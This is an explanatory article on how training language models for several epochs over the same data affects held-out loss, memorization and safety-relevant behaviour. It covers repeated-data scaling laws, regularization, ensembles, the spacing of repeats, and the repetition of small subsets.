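# Safety Side Effects of Training Language Models on Repeated Data

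## What it means to train on the same data many times

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous collection of existing writing, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Training on repeated data means training the model on some or all of that collection more than once. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), most developers made a single pass until about 2024. Since then, several passes, at least over the best material, have become common because the supply of good text grows far more slowly than the computing power available for training.

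Researchers have mostly judged repetition by how it affects a model's ability to predict text, and a few passes over the same data seem to do little damage. Measuring prediction doesn't show what else repetition changes, such as how much of its training text a model can recite or how reliably it follows a rule its developers trained into it.

### Predicting the next token

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. An optimization algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of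 numbers that make up the model) in a direction that would have lowered the loss. The average loss falls as this process repeats over trillions of tokens.

Training loss can fall for two different reasons. The model may learn regularities that help it predict any text, such as grammar, facts, or the way a proof usually runs, or its parameters may store the particular passage. In a single pass through text without duplicates, storing a passage doesn't reduce the loss because the model never sees that passage again. When a passage is repeated, a model that has stored it will predict it better than one that has only learned the language. Because the training algorithm only minimizes the loss, it encourages both kinds of learning.

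Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that as well. If this held-out loss falls, the model is getting better at text it has never trained on. A model is overfitting when further training still improves its fit to the training data but makes held-out loss worse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* by training on the same 0.1 billion tokens of mathematical text for as many as 180 passes. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose until about the 50th pass, then dropped sharply as held-out loss climbed. Loss on the most predictable half of the held-out tokens settled near zero, while loss on the least predictable quarter fell at first and then rebounded. Held-out loss averages over all tokens, so it understates harm that is limited to the hard ones.

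Learning to predict general text in this way is called pretraining, and it is the first and largest stage of building a model. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes later, the model trains on example prompts and responses and learns to imitate the responses. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Loop the Loopies!* that both stages use the same loss, but pretraining applies it to every token and fine-tuning only to the tokens of the response. They put conventional fine-tuning runs at 10 to 100 billion training tokens, compared with four trillion or more for pretraining.

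### Epochs, unique tokens and exposures

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of text and trains a model on all of it four times. Each complete pass is an epoch, so the number of epochs, R, is four. The number of unique tokens, U, is 100 billion. The number of training tokens, D, includes repeats, so D = R × U = 400 billion. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) uses this notation. Unique tokens are counted by their position in the text, so each occurrence of "the" on a page counts separately, but training on the page again adds no unique tokens. Our World in Data (2026) compares this to a learner who studies 100 photographs of birds several times; the dataset still contains 100 photographs.

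A passage's exposure count is the number of times the model has trained on it. A page that appears once in the example corpus has an exposure count of four, one for each epoch. If the same page appears under ten different web addresses, its count after four epochs is 40. The figures for U, R and D don't show this, because the ten copies count as unique text. To study the effect of exposure, researchers have to control it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, did this when training the Swiss model Apertus. They planted passages from old books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times, so they could later test which ones the model could reproduce.

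It is often unclear whether a published total is U or D. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the data sizes of well-known models in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* and warned that the totals in developers' reports "might not be strictly unique tokens".

### Four kinds of repetition

The simplest kind of repetition is to train on the whole corpus more than once. Every document is repeated equally often, so a single number, the epoch count, describes the repetition. Manacá-1B, a small model for Brazilian Portuguese, trained for roughly 42 billion tokens on a corpus of about 20.1 billion unique tokens, or about two epochs (*Manacá-1B*, 2026).

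More often, developers repeat only a valued subset, such as mathematics or encyclopedia articles, and draw the rest from text that the model sees once. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests this setup by repeating a high-quality subset a set number of times and filling the rest of the token budget with unrepeated web text. A single epoch count for the whole run is misleading in this case. Chai and Xiong calculate the number of unique tokens, U, from the total number of training tokens, D. If a fraction f of the training tokens comes from a subset repeated R<sub>sub</sub> times, then U = D × (1 − f + f/R<sub>sub</sub>). For a run of 400 billion training tokens in which a tenth comes from a subset repeated ten times, the formula gives 364 billion unique tokens. That is an average of only 1.1 passes, even though every passage in the subset has an exposure count of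 ten.

Some repetition is accidental. The web holds many copies of the same articles, licences and notices, and datasets built from the same web crawl overlap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, for example, describe their English sources as partially overlapping subsets of Common Crawl. Developers usually try to remove copies before training (deduplication), but they can miss some. Manacá-1B's developers removed near-duplicates within each source but did not search across sources, reasoning that the sources had little in common. The model sees the text in any remaining duplicates extra times, and epoch counts do not include these repeats.

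Lastly, developers run several epochs on a fine-tuning set, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Gao and colleagues report that conventional fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epoch. They found no sign of overfitting in their own supervised training, which used far larger batches and ran for about ten epochs, or two trillion training tokens in all. Fine-tuning sets contain the examples of refusing and hedging that shape a model's behavior, so fine-tuning repeats different material than pretraining does.

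Repeating data is different from training for longer. Open-1B, a model with a fully documented training run, was trained on 400 billion tokens from a pool of about 450 billion. This was 0.89 of an epoch, and no document came up twice, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026). With a pool twice the size, its developers could have trained it for twice as long without repeating anything.

On a small dataset, making the model larger can cause overfitting, just as repeating the data can. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million unique tokens. Held-out loss eventually rose as they added epochs. It also rose as they enlarged the model, even when they retuned the number of epochs for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model.

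The three quantities are easy to confuse because D = R × U, so changing the number of epochs must change at least one of the other two. Training for four epochs over 100 billion tokens differs from training for one epoch over the same tokens in both repetition and length. It matches a single pass over 400 billion fresh tokens in length, but uses only a quarter as much unique text. Chai and Xiong run both comparisons. The first shows whether a developer with no more data should keep training, and the second shows what that developer loses by not having more. A finding that repetition is harmless or harmful is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison the researchers made.

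### Why developers repeat text

Developers repeat data mainly because text is scarce. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be training on the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028. They also found that the datasets used to train notable language models had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

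Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes repetition. They began with about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and then multiplied the result by up to five to account for extra epochs. The quality cut alone would leave roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens to use once. Without repetition, the text would run out sooner than they forecast.

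Kim and colleagues cite annual growth of 300% in the computation spent on pretraining and 3% in web text. If both rates held for five years, computation would grow about a thousandfold and text by 16%. By the usual rule of thumb, the data needed grows with the square root of computation, so training would need some 32 times as much text. Epoch AI was less worried about the consequences in its later report, *AI in 2030*, from September 2025. It said that finding data for the largest runs of 2030 may be challenging, but that synthetic text and data such as images and video should make up the shortfall. Synthetic text often consists of web pages that another model has rephrased or translated. A rephrased page counts as new tokens, although the model may have already trained on the facts and names in it.

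Quality is a second reason to repeat data, even when text is plentiful. Developers can often choose between training on good text again and training on mediocre text for the first time. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) faced this choice for almost every source when they built Soofi S, an open German-English model. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, they report that they repeated the best web text and left out the large pools of medium-quality text entirely.

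### What developers disclose

Soofi S is also the best-documented case, because Droste and colleagues list an epoch count for every source. For the main phase of pretraining, they list two to six epochs for the high-quality and synthetic tiers and 8.4 for the scarcest material, the top tenth of a German web crawl. These repetitions expand a pool of 16.35 trillion tokens to 23.05 trillion. The run stopped after about 20 trillion, so the model completed somewhat fewer passes than listed.

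A model trained for one epoch of a data mix may still be trained on some documents several times, because the mix itself can contain repeats. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, trained for one epoch of a 5.93-trillion-token mix. Zuo and colleagues note that its developers allowed individual domains to repeat, up to a cap of four to seven passes. Apertus, a model with 15 trillion training tokens, was trained twice on its highest-rated code in the final stage. Manacá-1B's developers justified two epochs by the widely cited finding that repeating data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data.

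These are all open projects. The counts are mostly missing for the leading commercial models. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their figures because OpenAI and Google had not reported the size of the datasets or how often they used them. In a 2026 comparison table, Gao and colleagues had to enter "Unknown" for the pretraining tokens of gpt-oss, even though OpenAI has published the model's weights. Developers who publish weights generally don't publish this information either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open releases up to August 2026. Data size was available for 37 of them. But 27 of the releases came with weights and little else, including models from Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and none of these met the audit's standard for describing which domains the text came from. Without that description,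 outsiders cannot work out how often any kind of text was repeated in training. Disclosure has also declined in places. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave their sampling proportions, but its later reports have no equivalent.

### What is at stake

Most of the evidence that a few epochs do little harm comes from held-out loss and benchmark scores. Chai and Xiong state that they measure held-out loss and leave memorization to other studies. A good average on new text does not guarantee good results on four other outcomes that matter for safety.

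Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. A model that has memorized passages can output text that its developers never meant to distribute. If it has memorized the answers to a safety test, it can also pass the test without having the property the test is meant to measure.

If a model memorizes a passage about a person, anyone with access to the model might be able to extract the details or determine that the person's records were in the training data. To reduce this privacy risk, Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers throughout their web text.

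Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. People use that confidence to decide which answers to check, so they miss errors when a model is overconfident.

Trained-in behaviors are those that developers add on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty. They protect people only if they extend to requests unlike the training examples. A model trained many times on a small set of examples may have learned those examples better than the general rule they illustrate.

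## How much a repeated token is worth

The argument that repeating data for a few epochs is harmless rests on two premises. The first is that training on a token again during those epochs lowers held-out loss almost as much as training on a new one. The second is that models with equal held-out loss are alike in everything else that matters. Developers seldom state the second premise, but anyone who defends repetition with loss figures alone relies on it.

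Researchers have tested premise 1 with hundreds of training runs. Those runs can't settle premise 2, because they measured held-out loss, which is computed on text the model didn't train on. A model could learn to reproduce a thousand training passages with no change in its held-out loss. Testing premise 2 requires experiments that measure memorization and the other safety outcomes directly.

### The four-epoch rule

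When single-epoch training was the norm, some researchers advised against reusing any data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice by training more than 400 models. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and trained for up to 1,500 epochs. The researchers used subsets of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and always repeated the whole subset, reshuffling it after each pass.

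"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports a set of experiments that fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens but reduced the number of unique tokens. The largest model had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens. Its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher with four passes over 44 billion unique tokens than with one pass over 178 billion. On 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters showed no significant differences up to about four epochs. The rule that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data comes from these results.

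Muennighoff and colleagues also turned their results into a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts held-out loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. They started from the standard one, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and the third is the loss added by using too little data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their training runs.

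The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. To allow for repeats, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller "effective" amount of data, D′. They supposed that a model learns a fixed fraction of the information in a token each time it trains on it, so each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the shrinking values gives, to a good approximation:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e<sup>−(R − 1)/R\*</sup>)

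R − 1 is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the best fit was 15.4. After about 15 repeats, the repeated tokens have been worth 63% of fresh ones on average. (The formula also discounts parameters when a model is very large for its data.)

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. After four epochs, the exponential term is e<sup>−3/15.4</sup>, or 0.82, and the effective amount of data is 373 billion tokens, close to the 400 billion the model has processed. After 40 epochs, the model has processed 4,000 billion tokens, but the effective amount is only about 1,520 billion. The last 36 epochs were worth about a third as much as the same quantity of new text. However long training continues, the effective amount never exceeds 1,640 billion.

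The figure of 15 repeats comes from a fit that excluded some heavily repeated runs in which loss rose. Muennighoff and colleagues removed these runs as outliers because their formula could not represent such a rise. They expected suitable regularization (training methods that discourage overfitting) to prevent it.

### Measuring the value directly

Chai and Xiong avoided inferring the value of a repeat from a fitted law. They trained the same models on fresh data as well, so that they could compare a repeated run both with one epoch over the same U tokens (the data-matched baseline) and with one epoch over D fresh tokens (the compute-matched baseline). They define the value of a repeated token as

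η = (U<sub>eq</sub> − U) / (D − U)

where U<sub>eq</sub> is the amount of fresh data that would give the same loss in a single pass. A value of one means that repeats were as good as new text, and zero means that they added nothing.

In one of Chai and Xiong's runs, a model with about 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached a held-out loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. Measuring loss per byte keeps it from depending on how the text is split into tokens. The same model reached 1.0296 when trained on 50 billion fresh tokens. From their other fresh-data runs, Chai and Xiong estimated that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have matched the repeated run. The second pass over 25 billion tokens was worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, so η is 21.2/25, or about 0.85.

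That number is imprecise. The two losses differ by 0.0012, and Chai and Xiong treat any difference under 0.002 as noise. Shifting the repeated run's loss by up to 0.002 in either direction would give values of η from 0.63 to 1.12. The range is wide because loss falls so slowly with this much data that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to billions of tokens. It is therefore much easier to show that a second epoch gives almost the same loss as fresh data than to estimate how many fresh tokens it replaces.

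The main experiment was a grid of 175 runs on web text, with five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, budgets of 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and up to 16 epochs. Across all budgets, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens then lost value with further epochs, at a rate that depended heavily on the budget. At 300 training tokens per parameter, they were still worth about 0.65 of a fresh token on average after eight epochs. At five tokens per parameter, their value was zero or negative by then.

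### What four epochs cost

Against the compute-matched baseline, repetition has a cost, which Chai and Xiong call excess loss. Across the grid it followed a simple law:

ΔL = 0.0203 × z<sup>1.07</sup>, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

ΔL is in bits per byte. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, so repetition raises the loss more when a model makes more passes or has less unique text for its size. The N in this formula includes the embeddings, the table of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary.

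Chai and Xiong also give a critical epoch count, the point at which repeated tokens have been worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R<sub>c</sub> ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)<sup>0.24</sup>

This N excludes embeddings. The critical count is about four or five when the model is trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. It hardly depends on model size.

If a model with 0.3 billion parameters makes four passes over 1 billion unique tokens, and we ignore the difference between the two ways of counting parameters, then z = 3 × 0.3/1 = 0.9 and the excess loss is about 0.018 bits per byte. The model processes 4 billion tokens, or 13.3 per parameter, which gives a critical epoch count of 5.0, so four epochs are within the limit. Each further epoch increases D, which raises the limit slightly, so the run would cross it at about 5.4 epochs.

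Chai and Xiong trained a similar model, with about 252 million parameters. Its loss was 1.084 after one pass over 1 billion tokens and 1.007 after four passes. With 4 billion fresh tokens, the loss was 0.996. The three extra passes therefore gave 87% of the improvement that 3 billion new tokens would have brought. The remaining gap of about 0.011 is somewhat smaller than the 0.018 that the law gives for the model in the example.

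Premise 1 passes this test, but how many epochs count as "a few" depends on the combination of model and dataset, and on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, using 0.2 billion unique tokens per source. By 16 epochs, loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. They found that loss rose more on more predictable sources. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* found no single repetition threshold that holds for every domain. Repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics, but repeating Wikipedia more than twice made loss substantially worse.

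### Larger models and fixed data

Model size matters most when the dataset can't grow. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the change in each model's held-out loss, in bits per byte, relative to its loss after one epoch. Negative numbers mean the extra epochs helped.

| Parameters | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs | Lowest loss at |
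|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | −0.046 | −0.074 | −0.088 | −0.091 | −0.087 | 15.3 epochs |
| 252 million | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 | 7.9 epochs |
| 511 million | −0.067 | −0.101 | −0.102 | −0.070 | −0.009 | 5.8 epochs |
| 1 billion | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.068 | +0.019 | +0.191 | 4.1 epochs |
| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 | 3.6 epochs |

The second epoch helps every model. After that, the larger models' loss starts rising sooner and rises faster. The three smallest models, which the table omits, showed no clear rise in loss even at 64 epochs.

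The excess-loss law accounts for this, because z is proportional to N when U is fixed. The 127-million-parameter model has about eight unique tokens per parameter, while the 2-billion-parameter model has half a token per parameter. The larger model therefore has more spare capacity to keep lowering its training loss by storing passages, which doesn't help it predict text it hasn't trained on. In related runs, Chai and Xiong saw training loss keep falling in their larger models while held-out loss rose, which indicates overfitting rather than a failure of training.

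The pattern nearly vanished when larger models were given proportionally more unique text. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best epoch count on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5. A developer who doubles both the model and the dataset can therefore keep roughly the same number of epochs, but should plan on fewer if only the model doubles.

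### Runs that end worse than a single epoch

In the table, the 2-billion-parameter model ends up worse after 16 epochs than after one. The 2023 formula can't represent that, whatever constants go into it, because its effective amount of data always lies between U and D. Even if repeated tokens are worth nothing, the effective amount is U and the predicted loss is that of a single epoch.

Such runs are common under heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs in the grid with a single epoch over the same data. Of these, 21 ended worse than the single epoch, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte.

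Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dealt with this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/(U × R)<sup>β</sup> + P × (R − 1) × N/U

where P is one more fitted constant. A repeated token counts in full as data in the third term, and the last term charges for repeating it. When the charge outgrows the benefit, loss rises. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that each additional epoch did more damage than the last. Their law also fitted the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than the 2023 formula did, once they put back runs of up to 64 epochs. In Chai and Xiong's grid, a law with a penalty of this type had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for a law based on effective data.

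Others have proposed different equations for similar reasons. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that adding separate terms for model size and data is a mistake when data repeats, and propose a law that couples the two. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a law that can represent overfitting and whose predicted loss levels off at that of a model that has learned nothing.

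The choice of law affects both the advice to developers and how many times a model trains on each passage. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of any extra computing power into additional epochs than into larger models. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once the computing budget is big enough. They tested this by training the configuration predicted to be best under each law for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget. This was 950 million parameters and seven epochs under the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under theirs. Their model had lower held-out loss and trained on each passage less than half as many times.

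### Extrapolating to large models

All these laws come from small models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted theirs to models of up to 600 million parameters and found repetition less useful than the other laws suggest. In their law, a repeated token is worth less as the model or the amount of data per parameter grows. They estimate that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on roughly the amount of data that the Chinchilla law recommends.

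Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend for data per parameter. They note that inferring η from a fitted law magnifies small errors, for the same reason that η was hard to estimate in the 59-million-parameter run. When they inferred η this way on their own grid, the trend disappeared. But Qin and colleagues tuned a form of regularization for their runs, while Chai and Xiong used none, so the disagreement isn't settled.

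The difference between the two laws matters a good deal for large models. For a model with 70 billion parameters that makes four passes over 10 trillion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's law gives a z of 0.021 and an excess loss of about 0.0003 bits per byte, far too small to measure. Under Qin and colleagues' law, no number of repeats could be worth more than about a quarter of one fresh pass. Even so, with their constants, loss after four passes would be less than 1% higher than with 40 trillion fresh tokens, because new text improves a model little once it has trained on so much data. Both laws therefore predict that making four passes over the corpus would raise loss only slightly compared with using fresh data. They differ on whether the repeats would help enough to justify the computation. The model is more than a hundred times larger than any in either grid, so neither answer deserves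 much confidence.

Developers training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion unique tokens would probably run out of time before the model overfit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates that reaching the near-optimal stopping point could take more than 20 years at this scale. Overfitting is more of a concern when developers repeat a small, valued subset, because it has far fewer unique tokens per parameter than the full corpus.

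### Regularization and ensembles

The epoch limits above depend on the training method. Chai and Xiong used neither dropout nor weight decay, two common forms of regularization. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, so only values that the data keeps reinforcing stay large. When Lovelace and colleagues raised its strength from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the overfitting coefficient in their law fell by about 70%.

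Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together for each model size, using the 200-million-token dataset on which their larger models had overfitted. For the largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual setting. With this tuning, loss fell steadily as models grew, up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas the 1.4-billion-parameter model had previously done worse than the 600-million one. The tuned models trained for 8 to 16 epochs, well past the four-epoch rule.

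Changing what the model sees on each pass also helps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose. They then replaced some input tokens with random ones, had the model predict some texts backwards, and sometimes had it predict a token further ahead. The best combination lowered the minimum to 3.805. They took the idea from diffusion language models, which learn by reconstructing corrupted text and overfit more slowly. The benefit may depend on how many times the data repeats. When Chai and Xiong varied how they split the same text into tokens on each pass, loss rose by 0.010 bits per byte at four epochs but fell by 0.154 at 16.

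Kim and colleagues got larger gains from ensembles. They trained several models on the same data with different random starting points and orderings, then averaged the models' predictions. They estimated that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43 on this dataset, while an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.27. Combining larger models with larger ensembles did better still, and they calculated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match that result. Because running many models at once takes a lot of compute, they also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the improvement.

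The best settings for an ensemble bear on premise 2. Kim and colleagues found that large ensembles did best when each member trained for more epochs, with less weight decay, than would be ideal for a model used alone. Each member overfitted its training text more, and the ensemble had a lower held-out loss as a result. A lower held-out loss therefore doesn't show that a system has stored less of its training text.

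Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) have taken this the furthest in *q0*. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on only 100 million tokens, saving a copy every two epochs and teaching each new copy partly from the one before. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to the useful ones. Held-out loss was still improving after a total of 960 epochs across several training runs. The passages in that dataset were therefore repeated far beyond the range of the four-epoch rule, though the result does not show that one model can usefully make 960 passes.

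### Why loss rises late in training

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why averaging works. They analyzed a much simpler system than a language model. The system makes predictions from a fixed set of random features and adjusts only how much weight each one gets. This simplicity let them calculate how its error changes over repeated passes through the same examples.

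They split the expected error of an ensemble of K such models into two parts:

error = C<sub>shared</sub> + (C<sub>single</sub> − C<sub>shared</sub>)/K

C<sub>single</sub> is the error of one model, and C<sub>shared</sub> is the part of that error that any two models have in common. The difference between them comes from each model's random features. When the number of adjustable weights equals the number of training examples, the theory predicts that C<sub>shared</sub> stays bounded while the difference keeps growing, roughly with the square root of training time. Averaging K models divides the difference by K. An ensemble should therefore overfit less and have a later best stopping point, though it can't remove errors that all its members learned from the same data.

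Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models trained on 10 to 100 million unique tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, and larger models reached their minimum earlier. Averaging several models reduced and delayed the rise. Four averaged models also beat a single model twice as wide with the same training budget.

This agreement is encouraging but only qualitative. The predicted growth applies when there are as many weights as examples, and stops otherwise. Nobody knows exactly what the corresponding condition is for a language model. The theory makes late overfitting easier to understand, but developers can't use it to work out how many epochs to train for.

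### Spacing the repeats

Two runs can have the same N, U and R but differ in how soon each passage is repeated. Chai and Xiong tested the effect of this difference by training on the same data in different orders. In one, the model went through the whole dataset before starting over. In another, it trained on each block of text several times in a row before moving on. Repeating blocks back to back raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model saw each block the same number of times. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch made almost no difference.

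Zuo and colleagues propose that a repeat regains its full value once the model has forgotten the passage. To see how long forgetting takes, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text and measured its loss on passages it had seen at different points in training. The model predicted recent passages better than unseen text, but this advantage had largely faded after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. They then trained on repeated datasets of different sizes. With 4 billion tokens between repeats, loss fell as fast as on fresh data, though it stayed somewhat higher.

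They also repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with varying amounts of web text to space out the repeats. When each passage recurred every 0.85 billion tokens, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs. It peaked after about 125 epochs when the interval was 0.95 billion tokens, and after about 175 when it was 1.6 billion. All three figures are far higher than the four-epoch rule.

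Both experiments changed more than the spacing. In the mathematics experiment, wider spacing also meant more web text in the mix. Adding just 6% of web text improved results greatly while hardly changing the interval, so variety explains at least part of the gain. In the web-text experiment, wider spacing meant a larger dataset. Four billion tokens give a 100-million-parameter model 40 unique tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's law predicts an excess loss of only about 0.004 bits per byte after ten epochs, without giving forgetting a special role. Zuo and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that the data mixture confounds the comparison. Chai and Xiong's rearrangement is better evidence that spacing matters, but it shows only that repeating text back to back is harmful, not that waiting longer makes a repeat as useful as new text.

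Zuo and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when the model no longer predicts it noticeably better than unseen text. They treat whether someone could still extract the passage word for word as a separate question.

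## Repeating only part of the training data

When developers repeat a whole corpus, the model sees no new text after the first epoch, but when they repeat only a small subset, it continues to see new text alongside the repeated passages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) call the second case "a structurally different regime" in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*.

A scaling law based on the average epoch count can badly underestimate the harm. Suppose a model with 800 million parameters trains on 100 billion tokens and takes 10% of them from a subset repeated 100 times. The average is only 1.1 epochs, and Chai and Xiong's whole-corpus law gives an excess loss of about 0.00001 bits per byte for that average. In an experiment with these proportions, the model performed about as well as one with half as many parameters.

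### The first controlled study

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested the effect of repeating only part of the training data in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained every model for 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once, and 10% came from a small random subset that was repeated. The researchers kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset. For example, they could repeat 1% of the training data 10 times or 0.01% of it 1,000 times.

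Held-out loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, while a few repeats or a very large number did little damage. The 800-million-parameter model did worst with about 100 repeats of 0.1% of the data, when its loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. Hernandez and colleagues made such comparisons by measuring how loss falls with model size on unique text, then finding the size that would give the same loss as the model trained on repeated data. They called this the model's effective size.

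Damage peaked at fewer repeats in larger models. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, damage was greatest in models of around a billion parameters.

At the peak, training loss on the repeated subset was approaching zero, so the model had largely memorized it. Hernandez and colleagues used rough numbers to explain why training would favor memorization. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, and this takes up so much capacity that it predicts everything else only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is lower than 2.0, so training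 favors memorization even though it makes the model worse on all new text.

The same reasoning suggests why the damage peaks at an intermediate subset size. A model can't store a large subset that it sees only a few times, and a tiny subset takes up little capacity. An intermediate subset is small enough to store but large enough to displace other learning. This was a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't measure how many parameters held stored text.

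Some of the damage from repeated data persisted after fine-tuning. The researchers took a model trained on 90% repeated data, at the most harmful repeat count, and fine-tuned it on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated passages, but ended up performing like a model 1.6 times smaller than one trained on the code from scratch. This was an extreme case, because repetition had already reduced the model's effective size 73-fold.

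### Copying and induction heads

Repeated data harmed the model's ability to copy text more than it harmed held-out loss. Hernandez and colleagues measured copying by the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times in a row. A model that copies well should have low loss on the later copies, whether or not it saw the book in training. When 3% of training tokens were repeats, at the worst repeat count, the model copied as poorly as one up to three times smaller, while its held-out loss matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller.

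This is direct evidence against premise 2, the assumption that models with equal held-out loss are alike in everything else that matters. A slightly smaller model trained on unique text would have had the same held-out loss as the damaged model but would have copied much better. Copying is an ability rather than a safety property, but a developer looking only at the loss would have missed the difference.

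Copying depends partly on induction heads. These are a type of attention head, a component of transformer language models that brings information forward from selected earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the head promotes "sat on the mat" after the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the second uses those records to find what came after the earlier "cat". This works on any text, even random tokens, so it is a general skill rather than a stored phrase.

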